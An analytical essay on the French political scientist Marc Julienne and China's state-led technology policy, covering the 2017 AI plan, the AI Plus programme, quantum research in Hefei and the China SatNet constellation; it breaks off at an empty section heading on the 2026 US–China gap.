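# Marc Julienne on China's national AI strategy and state-led AI development

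## Marc Julienne's work and China's 2017 AI plan

Marc Julienne is a French political scientist who works on China's foreign and security policy. He directs the Center for Asian Studies at the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), a think tank in Paris. China's national AI strategy dates from July 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Ifri lists no study by Julienne of this strategy or of AI in general. He has written about how the Chinese state develops quantum technology and spaceflight, and his known statements on AI appear in a 2022 study of Chinese quantum research. Information on the AI strategy itself has to come from the plans and from the people who have translated and analysed them.

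### Career and publications

Julienne has a doctorate in political science and international relations from INALCO, the Paris institute for oriental languages, where he now teaches the international relations of Northeast Asia. He spent four years as a research fellow at the Foundation for Strategic Research, a Paris think tank, and in 2020 joined Ifri, also a Paris think tank, as head of China research. He has also been a visiting fellow in Berlin (2015), Shanghai (2017) and Taipei (2023). The author's note in Julienne (2022), the quantum study, lists his main subjects as Chinese foreign, security and defence policy, domestic politics and the changing national security apparatus, but does not include technology.

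Between May 2020 and April 2026, Ifri's English pages list thirty titles under Julienne's name, some with co-authors. Most concern diplomacy, including Taiwan, the war in Ukraine, the Pacific islands, and France's and Europe's dealings with Beijing. One, from 2022, looks at the Chinese army's difficulties in recruiting from an ageing population. Six of the thirty are about technology. Ifri published a general study of China's space ambitions in January 2021 and the first of two quantum studies in February 2022. Two papers from 2023 cover Guowang, a planned Chinese constellation of internet satellites, and the race to the Moon. The second quantum paper and one on Taiwan's space programme followed in late 2024.

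Ifri's publications on AI are by people other than Julienne. Nocetti (2019) treated AI as an instrument of power between the United States and China, and Pajot, in *A "DeepSeek Moment"?*, assessed the Chinese start-up DeepSeek. Ifri also helps coordinate the European Think-tank Network on China, whose 2026 report on Chinese technology lists Julienne's colleague John Seaman as an author, but not Julienne.

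In *China's Quest for a Quantum Leap*, published in October 2024, Julienne advised Europeans to closely examine any quantum partnership with China, partly because of "the central role of the Party and state" in that industry. Specialists call this arrangement a party-state, meaning that the Communist Party directs the state's institutions. The 2017 AI plan came out of the same system, and its opening lines present it as a response to the requirements of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council.

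### The plan of July 2017

The State Council completed the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. Creemers, Webster and colleagues had published an English version, *Full Translation* (2017), by 1 August.

Chinese planners had been moving towards AI for two years before the 2017 plan. DG Trésor's *Stratégie nationale en matière d’intelligence artificielle* (2017), a note by the French Treasury's office in Beijing, lists the steps. Made in China 2025, the manufacturing programme of May 2015, did not name AI, though it aimed to give Chinese brands 70% of the home market for industrial robots. "Internet+", a campaign to spread the internet through the whole economy, followed in July 2015, and the planning ministry added a three-year AI roadmap to it in May 2016. The roadmap was meant to support start-ups and new sources of growth, according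 to CSET's *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, a translation from a Georgetown University research centre. The 2017 plan was the first to treat AI as a national strategy in its own right, with goals for science, the economy, public administration and defence.

Its drafters were fairly candid about where China stood. They ranked the country second in the world for AI papers and patents and claimed a world lead in voice and image recognition. Against that they set a lack of major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, a lack of high-end chips, and too few top researchers. The plan's three stages run from catching up to leading:

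| Deadline | Technological target | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the world's advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications world-leading; China the primary centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

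China's 2017 AI plan called for rules to develop alongside the industry, with ethical norms in some areas by 2020, and a first set of AI laws and a capacity for security assessment by 2025.

China's 2017 plan aims for a lead in "some technologies and applications" by 2025 and overall leadership by 2030. It sets a 2025 target of 5 trillion yuan for the size of the related industries. DG Trésor overstated the 2025 goal when it reported in 2017 that China meant to be the world's number one in AI by that year, and it put the related industries at only 1 trillion yuan.

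Under the 2017 plan, AI-related industries are to be ten times as large as the AI industry itself by 2030. The State Council seems to have expected most of the economic gain to come from factories, hospitals, farms and cities that use AI, and much less from selling AI. Chinese policy has kept that emphasis since.

### How the state meant to carry it out

Industrial policy is government action, such as subsidies, public funds and procurement, to build up chosen industries. The 2017 plan is industrial policy, but looser than the word "plan" suggests. Under a principle that Creemers and colleagues translate as "Market-Dominant", companies choose their own technical routes and take the lead on product standards. The government remains responsible for planning, policy support, security, market regulation and ethical rules. But the same list of principles also includes making full use of the socialist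 system's ability "to concentrate forces to do major undertakings". The drafters did not explain what should happen when a company's choice conflicts with a national undertaking.

The 2017 plan used a "1 + N" formula for research. The "1" was a single large science programme for AI, covering basic theory and the technologies that many applications share. The "N" was the existing research programmes in chips, supercomputing, robotics, brain science, quantum computing and other fields, which were to add AI work or support it. Companies could expect tax relief, access to public data and help with acquisitions abroad. Military and civilian laboratories were to share results with each other.

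Under the 2017 plan, the top body is a leading small group for science and technology reform, which coordinates the work and deliberates on major tasks and policies. The Ministry of Science and Technology runs the research projects with other departments and houses an AI Plan Implementation Office for the daily work. A separate AI Strategy Advisory Committee studies long-range questions. Ministries then wrote their own plans. In December 2017 the industry ministry issued one for 2018–2020, and Triolo and Kania pointed out in *Translation* that it contained concrete measures of progress. The education ministry's plan, in CSET's *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*, gives instructions to provincial education departments and universities, and begins by stating that its purpose is to implement the State Council's plan.

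Funding is harder to trace. DG Trésor observed in 2017 that most Chinese plans of this type were general and omitted funding details. The state instead used investment funds, such as a 140 billion yuan semiconductor fund and a 100 billion yuan internet fund, neither of which was specifically for AI. DG Trésor's January 2025 note, *L’intelligence artificielle (IA) en Chine*, put public support for AI at 10 to 15 billion dollars a year since 2017, but it gave no breakdown, so the figure is best read as an order of magnitude.

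### AI Plus

The government's current programme for spreading AI through the economy is AI Plus (also written "AI+"), whose name echoes the "Internet+" of 2015. Strider's *The PRC’s 15th Five-Year Plan* dates its announcement to 2024. Implementation guidance followed in the summer of 2025. The programme is now part of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national economic and technological priorities for 2026–2030. The legislature passed that plan on 12 March 2026 and published it the next day.

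AI has moved a long way up the agenda. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Stanford University project, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, against six in its predecessor of 2021. Paul Triolo, one of the translators of the 2017 plan, wrote there that AI had stopped being one priority sector among many and now organised the wider industrial programme. A word count is a crude measure, but the contents support Triolo. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation of the full text, has a box on AI Plus with six headings:

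- science and technology, with language models built for research
- industry, from the control of power grids to plant breeding
- consumption, including AI phones and companionship apps
- public well-being, where AI is to help teachers and assist diagnosis in local clinics
- government, including market supervision, disaster relief and public security
- international cooperation, through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

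Nearly all of this concerns the use of AI. The more distant goal of a machine with general abilities appears only in a phrase about exploring pathways towards it, and the wording is open to interpretation. *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, translates the goal as "artificial general intelligence", the term American laboratories use. Johanna Costigan argued in the forum that the Chinese words mean "general-purpose" AI and describe a range of uses more than a human-like mind. She also noted that the government's 2026 work report left the term out. On her reading, officials allow companies to pursue general AI but do not want the whole industry to do so.

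### Self-reliance and the whole-of-nation system

The 2017 plan encouraged Chinese firms to buy companies abroad and foreign firms to open laboratories in China. The 2026 plan is the first since the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and self-reliance has become the main theme. The state intends to develop high-performance AI chips and the basic software to run them, and to build what EUCLERA translates as an "independent, controllable" ecosystem of hardware and software. It will also study the feasibility of very large computing clusters.

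New chips take years, however, and Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China pointed to a quicker remedy in the same plan, which is to make better use of the machines China already has. She cited figures from a state-backed think tank that put cloud utilisation at about 28% in China and 60% in the United States. Local governments had built data centres to meet regional targets, often with little regard for demand. Beijing now wants to decide where capacity goes and to route work to idle machines through a national computing network. Schaefer thinks state intervention can help most here, because money and orders can do little more to speed up chip engineering.

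The general method is called the "new whole-of-nation system", which concentrates the resources of the state, companies and research institutes on chosen technological goals. This is recognisably the "concentrate forces" principle of 2017. In March 2026 the planners promised to improve the system and to adopt "unconventional measures" for key technologies. The plan's chapter on the system applies this promise to integrated circuits, machine tools, instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI comes in the following section, among the frontier sciences. The measures are therefore aimed at technologies AI runs on rather than at AI itself, although MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) presented them as support for AI and quantum technology.

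The Jacques Delors Institute's *How is Europe responding to the eight pillars of the Chinese plan?* argues that the 15th plan extends the industrial strategy of Made in China 2025, with more emphasis on controlling whole supply chains. That seems right about the aims for AI, but the outside pressure and the amount of support the state is ready to organise have changed.

### Companies and the guidance fund

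A national champion is a company that the state backs or holds up as its country's leader in an industry. In 2017 DG Trésor applied the term to Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, which had grown large while China was gradually closing its internet to the outside. The European Think-tank Network on China's *Fragmented Europe* (2026) instead names the chipmaker SMIC, the electronics group Huawei and the battery maker CATL. None of these three primarily develops AI models. SMIC and Huawei matter to AI mainly because China needs its own chips. Under the whole-of-nation system, the Party expects national champions to innovate together with start-ups, smaller firms and research laboratories.

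In the five-year plan, the planners prefer the phrase "leading science and technology enterprises". These companies are to have a larger role in national research decisions, and more freedom over technical approaches, partners and spending when they work on state projects. Ben Murphy of CSET sees this as an admission of weakness. A larger share of discoveries comes from state universities and institutes in China than in the United States, and Chinese companies often fail to turn them into products. The previous plan had already called for a stronger role for companies. The new one repeats the call and gives it a whole chapter, which suggests to Murphy that the problem has grown worse. He also finds the new plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics". For example, it does not specify which companies will receive data from state-funded research.

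Procurement shows more clearly how the state gets companies to follow. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management reported in the DigiChina forum that the finance ministry had proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products when public buyers compare bids. Some data centres that install Chinese AI processors have reportedly had their power costs cut by up to half. In Sun's account, the state makes the domestic option the cheapest rather than ordering firms to build a particular model or buy a particular chip. Sun worries that these subsidies could back the wrong technologies.

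According to the European Think-tank Network on China, the government created a guidance fund in 2025 to provide one trillion yuan, or about 127 billion euros, for emerging technologies. A guidance fund is public money that the state invests in chosen industries, usually to attract private investors. This one appears to be the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund that the planners want to put to full use in the 15th Five-Year Plan. The money is not all for AI, since the fields the network lists are quantum computing, biotechnology, next-generation wireless networks and embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world.

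## Julienne's claim that Beijing is betting on breakthroughs such as AI

In *Le rêve quantique chinois* ("The Chinese Quantum Dream"), Julienne (2022) argued that China invests in quantum computing and AI to change the balance of power with the United States. The 2025 guidance fund covers both quantum computing and AI in robots.

### The argument

Julienne argues that China would need several decades to match American forces in numbers and quality, so Beijing counts less on catching up than on one or more technological breakthroughs that would redistribute power between states. He considers AI and quantum physics among the most promising candidates and says the Chinese state invests heavily in both. He makes this argument in two sentences, in a passage on official policy towards quantum research.

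Julienne uses the term *technologie de rupture*, or breakthrough technology, for a technology that could change the balance of economic or military power. Because the term refers to a technology's effects, a breakthrough can come from years of gradual improvement as well as from a sudden discovery.

AI appears only briefly elsewhere in the study. Julienne compares its strategic importance for states with that of quantum physics, and notes that the drafters of the 2017 AI plan wanted to combine the two fields into a very powerful quantum AI. In an October 2024 paper, he returned to the idea that China looks to breakthroughs to shift the balance of power, but the paper's summary covers quantum technology and does not mention AI. His last known remarks on AI are in the 2022 study, which came out before ChatGPT and the broad American restrictions on chip sales to China, both of which arrived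 late that year.

### The official texts behind it

Julienne gives no source for the sentence about catching up. The nearest evidence comes from a research plan and a speech.

The research plan is the 13th Five-Year Plan for science and technology innovation, published in 2016. It defines breakthrough technologies as those that could alter technological, economic, social and ecological patterns and win a competitive advantage in the next industrial transformation. It lists mobile internet first, the quantum computer second and AI third. Julienne reads this order as a ranking of research priorities. He may be right, but the order of a list is weak evidence of priority. The definition matters more for his argument, and it is about industry and doesn't mention arms. AI's third place was also soon out of date, because the State Council issued a separate national plan for AI in 2017.

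Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, gave the speech to a meeting of scientists on 11 September 2020. He told them that the main contradiction in Chinese society was between people's growing wish for a better life and unbalanced, unequal development, and that China needed more innovation for the well-being of its people. Julienne quotes these lines to show that the leadership treats innovation as the main engine of national development. They support that point, but they contain nothing about getting round American military power. Xi came closer to that subject in October 2020, when he told the Politburo, the Party's leadership body, that faster progress in quantum technology mattered for national security as well as for development. Julienne cites no equivalent speech about AI.

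Governments can want a promising technology for many reasons, so China's heavy spending on AI would look much the same whether or not Beijing had given up on matching American forces ship for ship. Julienne's own survey of national quantum strategies includes an American law of 2018 and a French plan of 2021 worth 1.8 billion euros. The United States funds quantum research even though it has no stronger army to catch up with.

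Timing also weakens the quantum half of the argument. Julienne thinks practical quantum computing is probably several decades away, which is about as long as he gives China to catch up by ordinary military means, so it would save China little time. AI suits the argument better because companies and armies already use it.

USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), from a commission that advises the US Congress, also warns that Chinese progress in AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and battery storage could tip the global balance of power. China would first have to overcome American restrictions, a weak economy and the inefficiencies of state-directed innovation. Julienne's claim about what Beijing intends is harder to establish than this forecast of consequences.

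### Conventional forces

Julienne's other work makes the phrase "less on catching up" hard to accept without qualification. *Modernizing the People's Liberation Army* (Ifri, 2022), which he wrote with Constantin Lagraulet and which came out eight months after the quantum study, describes an army that aims to be smaller, more professional and ready for high-intensity combat. A 2016 reform had already shortened its chain of command. Better soldiers and a simpler command are ways of catching up in quality, which the quantum study had treated as secondary.

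One finding about the army does help Julienne's case. He and Lagraulet expect China's ageing population to put pressure on defence budgets and military pay in the medium and long term. If they are right, a conventional build-up will get more expensive the longer it lasts, and Beijing will have more reason to look for a cheaper alternative.

Three years later, on 3 September 2025, China showed the results of its build-up in a military parade through Beijing for the 80th anniversary of the end of the Second World War. Julienne discussed the parade on Ifri's podcast, and the episode's description lists hypersonic missiles, manoeuvring ballistic systems and underwater drones among the new technology. According to the Royal Higher Institute for Defence in Belgium, China displayed its full nuclear triad for the first time, meaning missiles it can launch from land, submarines and aircraft. Asia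 Society's *China’s Victory Parade Flexes Military and Diplomatic Clout* reports that the parade also included the J-35, a stealth fighter for aircraft carriers.

The triad and the J-35 are plain cases of catching up, since the United States has had stealth aircraft, and nuclear weapons on all three platforms, for decades. The missiles don't fit easily into Julienne's choice between catching up and breaking through. Western analysts cited by the Asia Society thought that some of the missiles, in large numbers, could overwhelm the defences of American ships. If so, China could use weapons it can already build to threaten the US Navy, without an equal navy of its own or a revolution in AI or quantum physics.

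According to the Asia Society, the army gave unmanned systems as much prominence as missiles at the parade. It showed two very large underwater drones, truck-mounted drones that resemble escorts for fighter jets, and robotic dogs with some AI features. The Diplomat (2025) linked such equipment to the war in Ukraine, where AI in drones has been useful for quick decisions and precise targeting. In these examples AI improves weapons that are part of the general modernisation, so it is difficult to separate a bet on AI from the catching up it was supposed to replace.

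A parade is selective evidence because it favours weapons that can be put on display, such as missiles, over software for planning or intelligence work. It also doesn't show how much money went to each item. Still, the parade and the army study together rule out the strong version of Julienne's claim, that Beijing has made catching up in conventional forces secondary. They are consistent with a weaker version, that Chinese leaders doubt conventional forces will be enough and are looking for a breakthrough as well. *New Frontiers of Chinese Defense Innovation* (Kania, 2018) took roughly that position four years before Julienne, describing an army that was trying to leap ahead as well as catch up and for which AI was critical. The evidence from 2025 fits Kania's account of both aims better than Julienne's ranking of catching up below breakthroughs.

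### AI for the whole economy

Polytechnique Insights' *China* (2026), an article by Alicia Piveteau based on the views of the political scientist Pierre Sel, offers a different reading, in which AI is central to the Party's economic model. In this account, the Party mainly wants companies and citizens to use generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, as widely as possible. That formulation is Piveteau's, and Sel, an associate expert at the Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank, adds detail and a good deal of caution.

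Official Chinese figures suggest that AI is already widely used. In one survey, more than 78% of companies used some form of it, for tasks ranging from customer service to logistics. In February 2026 the authorities counted 600 million users of generative AI among 1.125 billion internet users. Sel has "serious doubts" about the quality of this adoption, and the figures give some grounds for doubt. A company with a chatbot on its website counts as a user, just like one that has reorganised its warehouses. The authorities also report more than 600 billion queries a day, or about a thousand per user, which probably includes a lot of automated traffic or measures something other than questions from people.

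The best argument for the economic reading is what the planners wrote. Both the 2017 plan and AI Plus focus mostly on using AI across the economy, and their goals are detailed and backed by ministries. No comparable text supports Julienne's argument.

China's shortage of advanced chips also gives it good reason to spread models that are good enough, and less reason to stake everything on having the strongest one. Sel considers China's technical and human resources comparable to those of the United States and sees the gap in computing power. China may not have the most powerful models or chips, but its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the most downloaded in the world, although according to the article a download does not necessarily lead to use.

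Two French analyses also suggest that China's progress in AI has not depended on breakthroughs. *China's AI Rise* (2026), from IRIS, another Paris think tank, attributes the country's advance to engineering skill, rational investment and industrial organisation rather than a stroke of genius. Pajot came to a similar view of DeepSeek in 2025, calling its work a significant optimisation of existing technology. This does not necessarily undermine Julienne's claim, which concerns the effects of AI on the balance of power. Cheap, well-engineered models could have large effects if enough companies and armies adopted them.

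The economic reading also has a weakness, because it relies on public plans that the government writes for ministries, provinces and companies. Officials have little reason to explain in such documents how they hope to overcome the American army, so their silence proves little. The 2017 plan did include goals for defence.

Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, puts domestic politics first, describing China's AI race as inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. That need could limit either strategy, whether spreading AI to every office and household or pushing ahead of the Americans, because the Party would also have to keep the technology under its control.

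### Both goals at once, and how to tell them apart

Julienne seems to think that Beijing can pursue economic and military goals together. *La Chine peut miser sur les technologies quantiques pour surpasser les Etats-Unis* (Guibert and Larousserie, 2022), Le Monde's report on the quantum study, quotes him as saying that China expects technology to cure all of society's ills and to drive national development, whether social, economic or military. He added that the Chinese look first for applied innovation. On that broader view, wide use of AI in the economy is one way China would gain power.

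AI has both civilian and military uses. The same software can read satellite images for farmers or for an army, and it runs on the same chips. IRIS also says that weak demand at home pushes China to export AI models and semiconductors, and that championing open-source AI serves its geopolitical ambitions.

The reply is probably correct, but it needs to go further, because almost any Chinese investment in AI fits a theory in which Beijing wants everything. The two goals lead to different decisions when they compete for something scarce, such as advanced chips, good researchers or public money, and officials have to choose between them.

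Military budgets would be the most useful evidence. Julienne's claim would gain support if AI took a growing share of Chinese spending on weapons and equipment over several years while the share for ships, aircraft and missiles fell. If both grew, that would fit Kania's description of an army that is catching up and trying to leap ahead. Procurement contracts would show who is buying AI and why. If most orders came from hospitals, local governments and state companies, the economic reading would look stronger.

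It would also help to know who decides what researchers work on. There is some evidence for quantum technology, but it is mixed. Julienne found in 2022 that the army was very interested but did not yet appear to be a central actor, perhaps because the technology was immature and the state preferred to concentrate money and talent in a few universities. The USCC describes closer links, with state laboratories and defence companies tied to the army's purchasing system so that military needs can steer research and discoveries can feed into procurement. Comparable evidence for AI would be more useful than another strategy document. So would evidence on whether China's best chips go mainly to training the most capable models possible or to running ordinary services for hundreds of millions of people.

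Neither Julienne nor Sel gives such figures for AI. The French Treasury's estimate of public support does not help either, because it does not separate military from civilian spending.

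## How the party-state runs a technology in Julienne's quantum and space studies

Julienne worked out who sets the priorities for quantum research, who pays for it and which laboratories do the work. His 2022 study moves from Party speeches and national plans to individual professors and the companies they founded. His work on space describes how the government created a national champion from scratch.

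### Party priorities and ministry money

The study covers quantum computing and quantum communication. A quantum computer works with qubits, which can be in a mixture of the states 0 and 1. In theory it could finish calculations that would take an ordinary supercomputer thousands of years. Quantum communication sends encryption keys as particles of light, and anyone who intercepts the particles disturbs them, which alerts the sender and receiver.

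Xi Jinping has given quantum technology a good deal of personal attention. He visited the country's main quantum laboratory in April 2016 and praised progress on quantum computers in his New Year address for 2018. In his October 2020 speech to the Politburo, which Julienne considers his most striking on the subject, Xi admitted to gaps in independent innovation and supply chain security.

In 2016, the 13th Five-Year Plan for science and technology innovation placed quantum control and quantum information second among 13 scientific questions of strategic importance. The same year, the Ministry of Science and Technology started a quantum control and quantum information programme. It publishes guidelines and calls for proposals every year in six fields, including quantum communication, computing and precision measurement. By 2019 it had launched 87 projects, 31 of them for young researchers.

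Julienne calculates that the ministry spent 1.35 billion yuan, or about 176 million euros, on this programme between 2016 and 2020, though he had to estimate the figure for 2017. Annual spending fell quickly, perhaps because the largest projects came first and were still running. For 2020, the ministry cut its draft budget from 125 million yuan to 91 million. The total excludes the quantum satellite programme and any spending by the army, provinces, universities and private companies. Julienne thinks China is among the world's largest investors in the field, but he doesn't estimate its total spending. He notes that some reports quote a figure of 10 billion dollars without giving a source or method.

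The missing part is large. According to MERICS (2024), a Berlin-based China research institute, construction of the national quantum laboratory alone began with 7 billion yuan, five times what the ministry's programme cost over five years. MERICS put total government spending at about 15 billion dollars but warned that the exact amount is in question.

### Hefei

The University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) is in Hefei, about 400 km from Shanghai, and answers directly to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research body. Its quantum department dates from 2001 and takes part in most big national projects. Julienne counted 55 senior researchers, 24 postdoctoral researchers and 171 doctoral students there. More than half of the senior researchers had trained partly abroad, most often in Europe.

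Pan Jianwei, who heads the department, wrote his doctoral thesis in Vienna under the physicist Anton Zeilinger, worked in Heidelberg on a European Union fellowship and returned to Hefei in 2008.

Other centres have grown up around USTC or in competition with it. A 2011 scheme of the education and finance ministries linked USTC with Nanjing University, two institutes of the Academy and the army's National University of Defence Technology. The city of Beijing founded its own quantum academy in 2017. Tsinghua University, also in Beijing, has a centre too. Its executive director, Duan Luming, returned from the University of Michigan through Thousand Talents, a state programme to bring back Chinese scientists.

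State arms companies have also gone to Hefei for research. In November 2017 the shipbuilding group CSIC agreed to set up three joint laboratories with USTC, for quantum navigation, communication and detection. Julienne also thinks USTC and the army's university probably work closely together, but he infers this from their shared centre and the general policy of "civil-military fusion", and doesn't describe any joint project. The army has since become more open about its plans. In January 2026 its Information Support Force announced that it was developing more than ten types of experimental equipment combining quantum technology with supercomputing, according to Cheung (2026) in *Decade of Policy Support Drives Quantum Breakthroughs*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank.

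Companies come last in this system, and most of those Julienne describes grew out of university laboratories or depend on them. In 2017, two USTC professors co-founded Origin Quantum, which builds quantum computers. QuantumCTek, which makes quantum communication equipment, came out of USTC in 2009, and Pan owned 11% of it. The online retail group Alibaba set up a joint quantum laboratory with the Academy in 2015, but MERICS reports that Alibaba and the search company Baidu both closed their quantum computing teams in 2023. In March 2024, the state-owned operator China Telecom bought 23% of QuantumCTek and 41% of the voting rights. *How Innovative Is China in Quantum?* (2024), by the Washington think tank ITIF, found only around 14 private firms that contributed significantly to the technology.

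The dates in Julienne's study suggest that universities often moved before the central government, although he describes the government as mobilising them for the quantum race. USTC had its quantum department 15 years before the ministry's programme, and Pan was already thinking about a satellite in 2007. Cheung attributes Hefei's success partly to these bottom-up origins, and MERICS describes quantum scientists lobbying for funds at the National People's Congress, China's legislature. All of this still happened within the state, since USTC is a public university and a national science plan had listed quantum control as early as 2006. But Beijing seems to have picked a group that was already succeeding and then given it far more money.

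### Results

The first results Julienne credits are in computing. "Quantum advantage" is the point at which a quantum machine completes a calculation that an ordinary computer could not finish in a reasonable time. Google announced the first such result in 2019. In December 2020 Pan's team announced that Jiuzhang, a processor that uses particles of light, had reached quantum advantage. Jiuzhang took 200 seconds to complete a task that the team estimated would take one of the world's fastest supercomputers 2.5 billion years. In June 2021 the team announced that Zuchongzhi, a 66-qubit processor made of superconducting circuits, had also reached it. Zuchongzhi took a little over an hour to complete a calculation estimated to take an ordinary computer at least eight years.

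Julienne treats these comparisons with caution. Many physicists consider them of little relevance because they ignore qubits' high error rates. Each machine also showed its advantage on only one calculation, which had no scientific or practical use.

He rates China's position in communication higher. The Beijing–Shanghai line, which opened in September 2017, carries quantum keys through more than 2,000 km of optical fibre for government, banks and defence. Only about 1% of the light survives 100 km of fibre, so 32 relay stations regenerate the key along the way. The line is therefore not quantum from end to end, and an intruder inside a relay could in principle obtain the key. By the end of 2024 the national network had grown to about 10,000 km and 20 cities, but Cheung reports only about 800 user terminals. In his account, China built the backbone when it had no commercial justification.

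The Mozi satellite, launched in August 2016, avoids most of the loss in fibre by sending light through space. In 2017 it delivered pairs of entangled photons, particles whose properties remain linked at any distance, to ground stations 1,200 km apart. It also supplied the encryption keys for a video call between Beijing and Vienna. In 2020 the team used it to create keys that the satellite could not read, but at a rate of only 0.1 bits per second. A common 256-bit key would take more than 40 minutes at that rate, while Mozi passes over a given area for about six minutes.

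Mozi is also the best example of what the state contributed. Zeilinger hoped to get funding for a quantum satellite from the European Space Agency and Pan from its Chinese counterpart, and they agreed to work together on whichever project was funded first. According to the French physicist Pierre Lemonde, the Europeans refused because the mission lacked scientific ambition, since ground laboratories had demonstrated the physics long before. China paid for it anyway. Julienne accepts that the satellite led to no fundamental discovery, but argues that its purpose was technological and that its possible uses, such as secure links to embassies and armed forces, are strategic.

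He draws a similar conclusion about Chinese quantum science as a whole, which has excelled at new experiments while fundamental discoveries still come mostly from Europe and North America. Some observers think an authoritarian state cannot produce real breakthroughs, because researchers under surveillance avoid risk. Others expect China to produce them through the sheer scale of its engineering workforce, patents and spending. The quantum results count against the first view but don't settle the question. In May 2021, Xi said that scientists needed more freedom over technical directions and spending, while the Party was tightening ideological control of universities. Julienne suggests that Beijing may exempt a few strategic fields from that control, as it did with nuclear physics and ballistic missiles under Mao.

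### The weaknesses in the 2024 brief

By October 2024 Julienne was more concerned with what could hold China back. *China's Quest for a Quantum Leap* cites limited private investment, heavy reliance on the state, and tensions with the United States that could cut Chinese laboratories off from essential technology.

Investment has picked up since then, easing the shortage of capital, but the sector still relies on the state, as Julienne described. Cheung cites estimates that Chinese quantum companies had raised 11.2 billion yuan in total by mid-March 2026, about a fifth of it since the start of that year. The number of companies rose from 93 in 2023 to 153 in 2025. Much of the money is public. When the computer maker QBoson raised 1 billion yuan in March 2026, an investment company owned by the city of Beijing and an arm of a state bank led the round.

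China already faced a risk of isolation in 2024. The United States had put QuantumCTek on its trade blacklist in 2021 and added Origin Quantum in 2024. In September 2024 it also restricted exports of the refrigerators that keep superconducting processors close to absolute zero. Canada and several European countries also introduced licences for quantum equipment, but MERICS found that disagreements over technical details and each country's commercial interests were weakening these controls. China also isolates its own scientists. Institutions hold the passports of "strategic scientists", and Pan reportedly can no longer travel abroad. In a chapter on space cooperation, Julienne wrote that China might soon have to rely only on itself, but that it was used to doing so.

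The brief is part of ReConnect China, a research project funded by the European Commission, and makes three recommendations for Europe. Julienne advises Europeans to examine Chinese partnerships and investment carefully, and to keep up with quantum applications and technical standards so that they do not depend entirely on foreign ones. He also thinks Europe could help prevent the United States and China from splitting into separate sets of norms. The first and third recommendations conflict somewhat, since common norms require some of the contact that closer scrutiny discourages.

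### China SatNet, a champion made by decree

The state built on an existing university group in quantum research, but founded a company for satellite internet. In Ifri's *China in the Race to Low Earth Orbit* (2023), Julienne describes how the government set up China SatNet in April 2021 to build Guowang ("national network"), a constellation of 12,992 satellites. It wanted to catch up with Starlink, the American company SpaceX's network, and to bring order to several scattered Chinese programmes. Beijing dropped two earlier state projects, Hongyun and Hongyan, according to *Chinese LEO satellite Internet update* (2025).

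SatNet started with strong political backing. Caixin's *China Opens State-Owned Satellite Internet Company* (2021) reported that a vice premier attended its opening. Satellite Markets' *A Rising China in the Global Satellite Market* adds that the company had the same rank as the three big state telecom operators and an effective monopoly on communications satellites in low orbit. Yet it launched only about ten satellites in its first three and a half years, and none of them was part of a working Chinese equivalent of Starlink.

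A Shanghai company overtook SatNet, putting the first batch of its rival Qianfan constellation into orbit while SatNet still had no clear timetable (Hope, 2024, *A ‘Chinese Starlink’ Launches New Era For Domestic Space Industry*). SatNet then recovered, and by January 2026 it had launched 154 Guowang satellites, plus 24 for tests, against 108 for Qianfan (MERICS, 2026). That is still little more than 1% of the planned constellation, and SatNet would have to launch more than 2,500 satellites a year to finish by the end of 2030. The state could create a single responsible company and claim orbits by decree, but it could not produce cheap rockets or a business model that way. In 2023, Julienne had listed financing and the unproven business model among the project's main problems.

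SatNet also relies on older state aerospace companies and on start-ups such as GalaxySpace. The start-ups' independence is doubtful. In Ifri's *China's Ambitions in Space* (2021), Julienne found that most of the new space entrepreneurs came from the traditional aerospace industry or the military, and that private firms barely competed with the state conglomerates. He also found that the official space agency was mainly a front for international cooperation, while the army and the state administration for defence industry made the real decisions. An article in The Space Review describes the conglomerates more favourably, as a source of staff, research and finance without which the commercial firms could hardly have started.

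### What could carry over to AI

Julienne does not apply the quantum and space cases to AI, so any comparison is an inference from his work. Several features of the model seem to come from the way China is governed, and could appear in AI as well:

- Local governments duplicate each other's efforts. Cheung counts at least 12 provincial governments with quantum plans, in a market too small for 12 separate industries. Local authorities made a similar mistake with data centres.
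- The state invests early and buys early, which keeps companies alive before they have other customers but can also pay for equipment that few people use.
- Progress depends on foreign equipment that Washington can restrict. In quantum computing this includes refrigerators, and in AI it is mainly chips.
- Published budgets cover only part of the spending, so outsiders can easily misjudge the total.

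Other features depend on the technology. Quantum research needs costly equipment at a handful of public institutes, and its first applications are in defence and security, so MERICS judged it the field best suited to the whole-of-nation system. AI has a large civilian market, and private companies can earn money from it without waiting for a ministry. SatNet's monopoly is also hard to copy in AI, because a satellite network needs orbits and radio frequencies that governments register internationally, and training an AI model requires neither.

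The Party would find it harder to grant AI the exemption from ideological control that Julienne imagined for quantum physics. Leaving a physicist in Hefei alone carries little political risk, but a chatbot answers the public's questions, including questions about the Party.

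## Does state direction explain China's progress in AI?

In 2026 the best Chinese AI models were roughly four to nine months behind the best American ones, depending on who measured the gap and when. That is a small gap for a country that has been unable to buy the most advanced American chips freely since late 2022. State support, private engineering and knowledge from American models all contributed to China's progress, but not equally.

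### The gap in 2026

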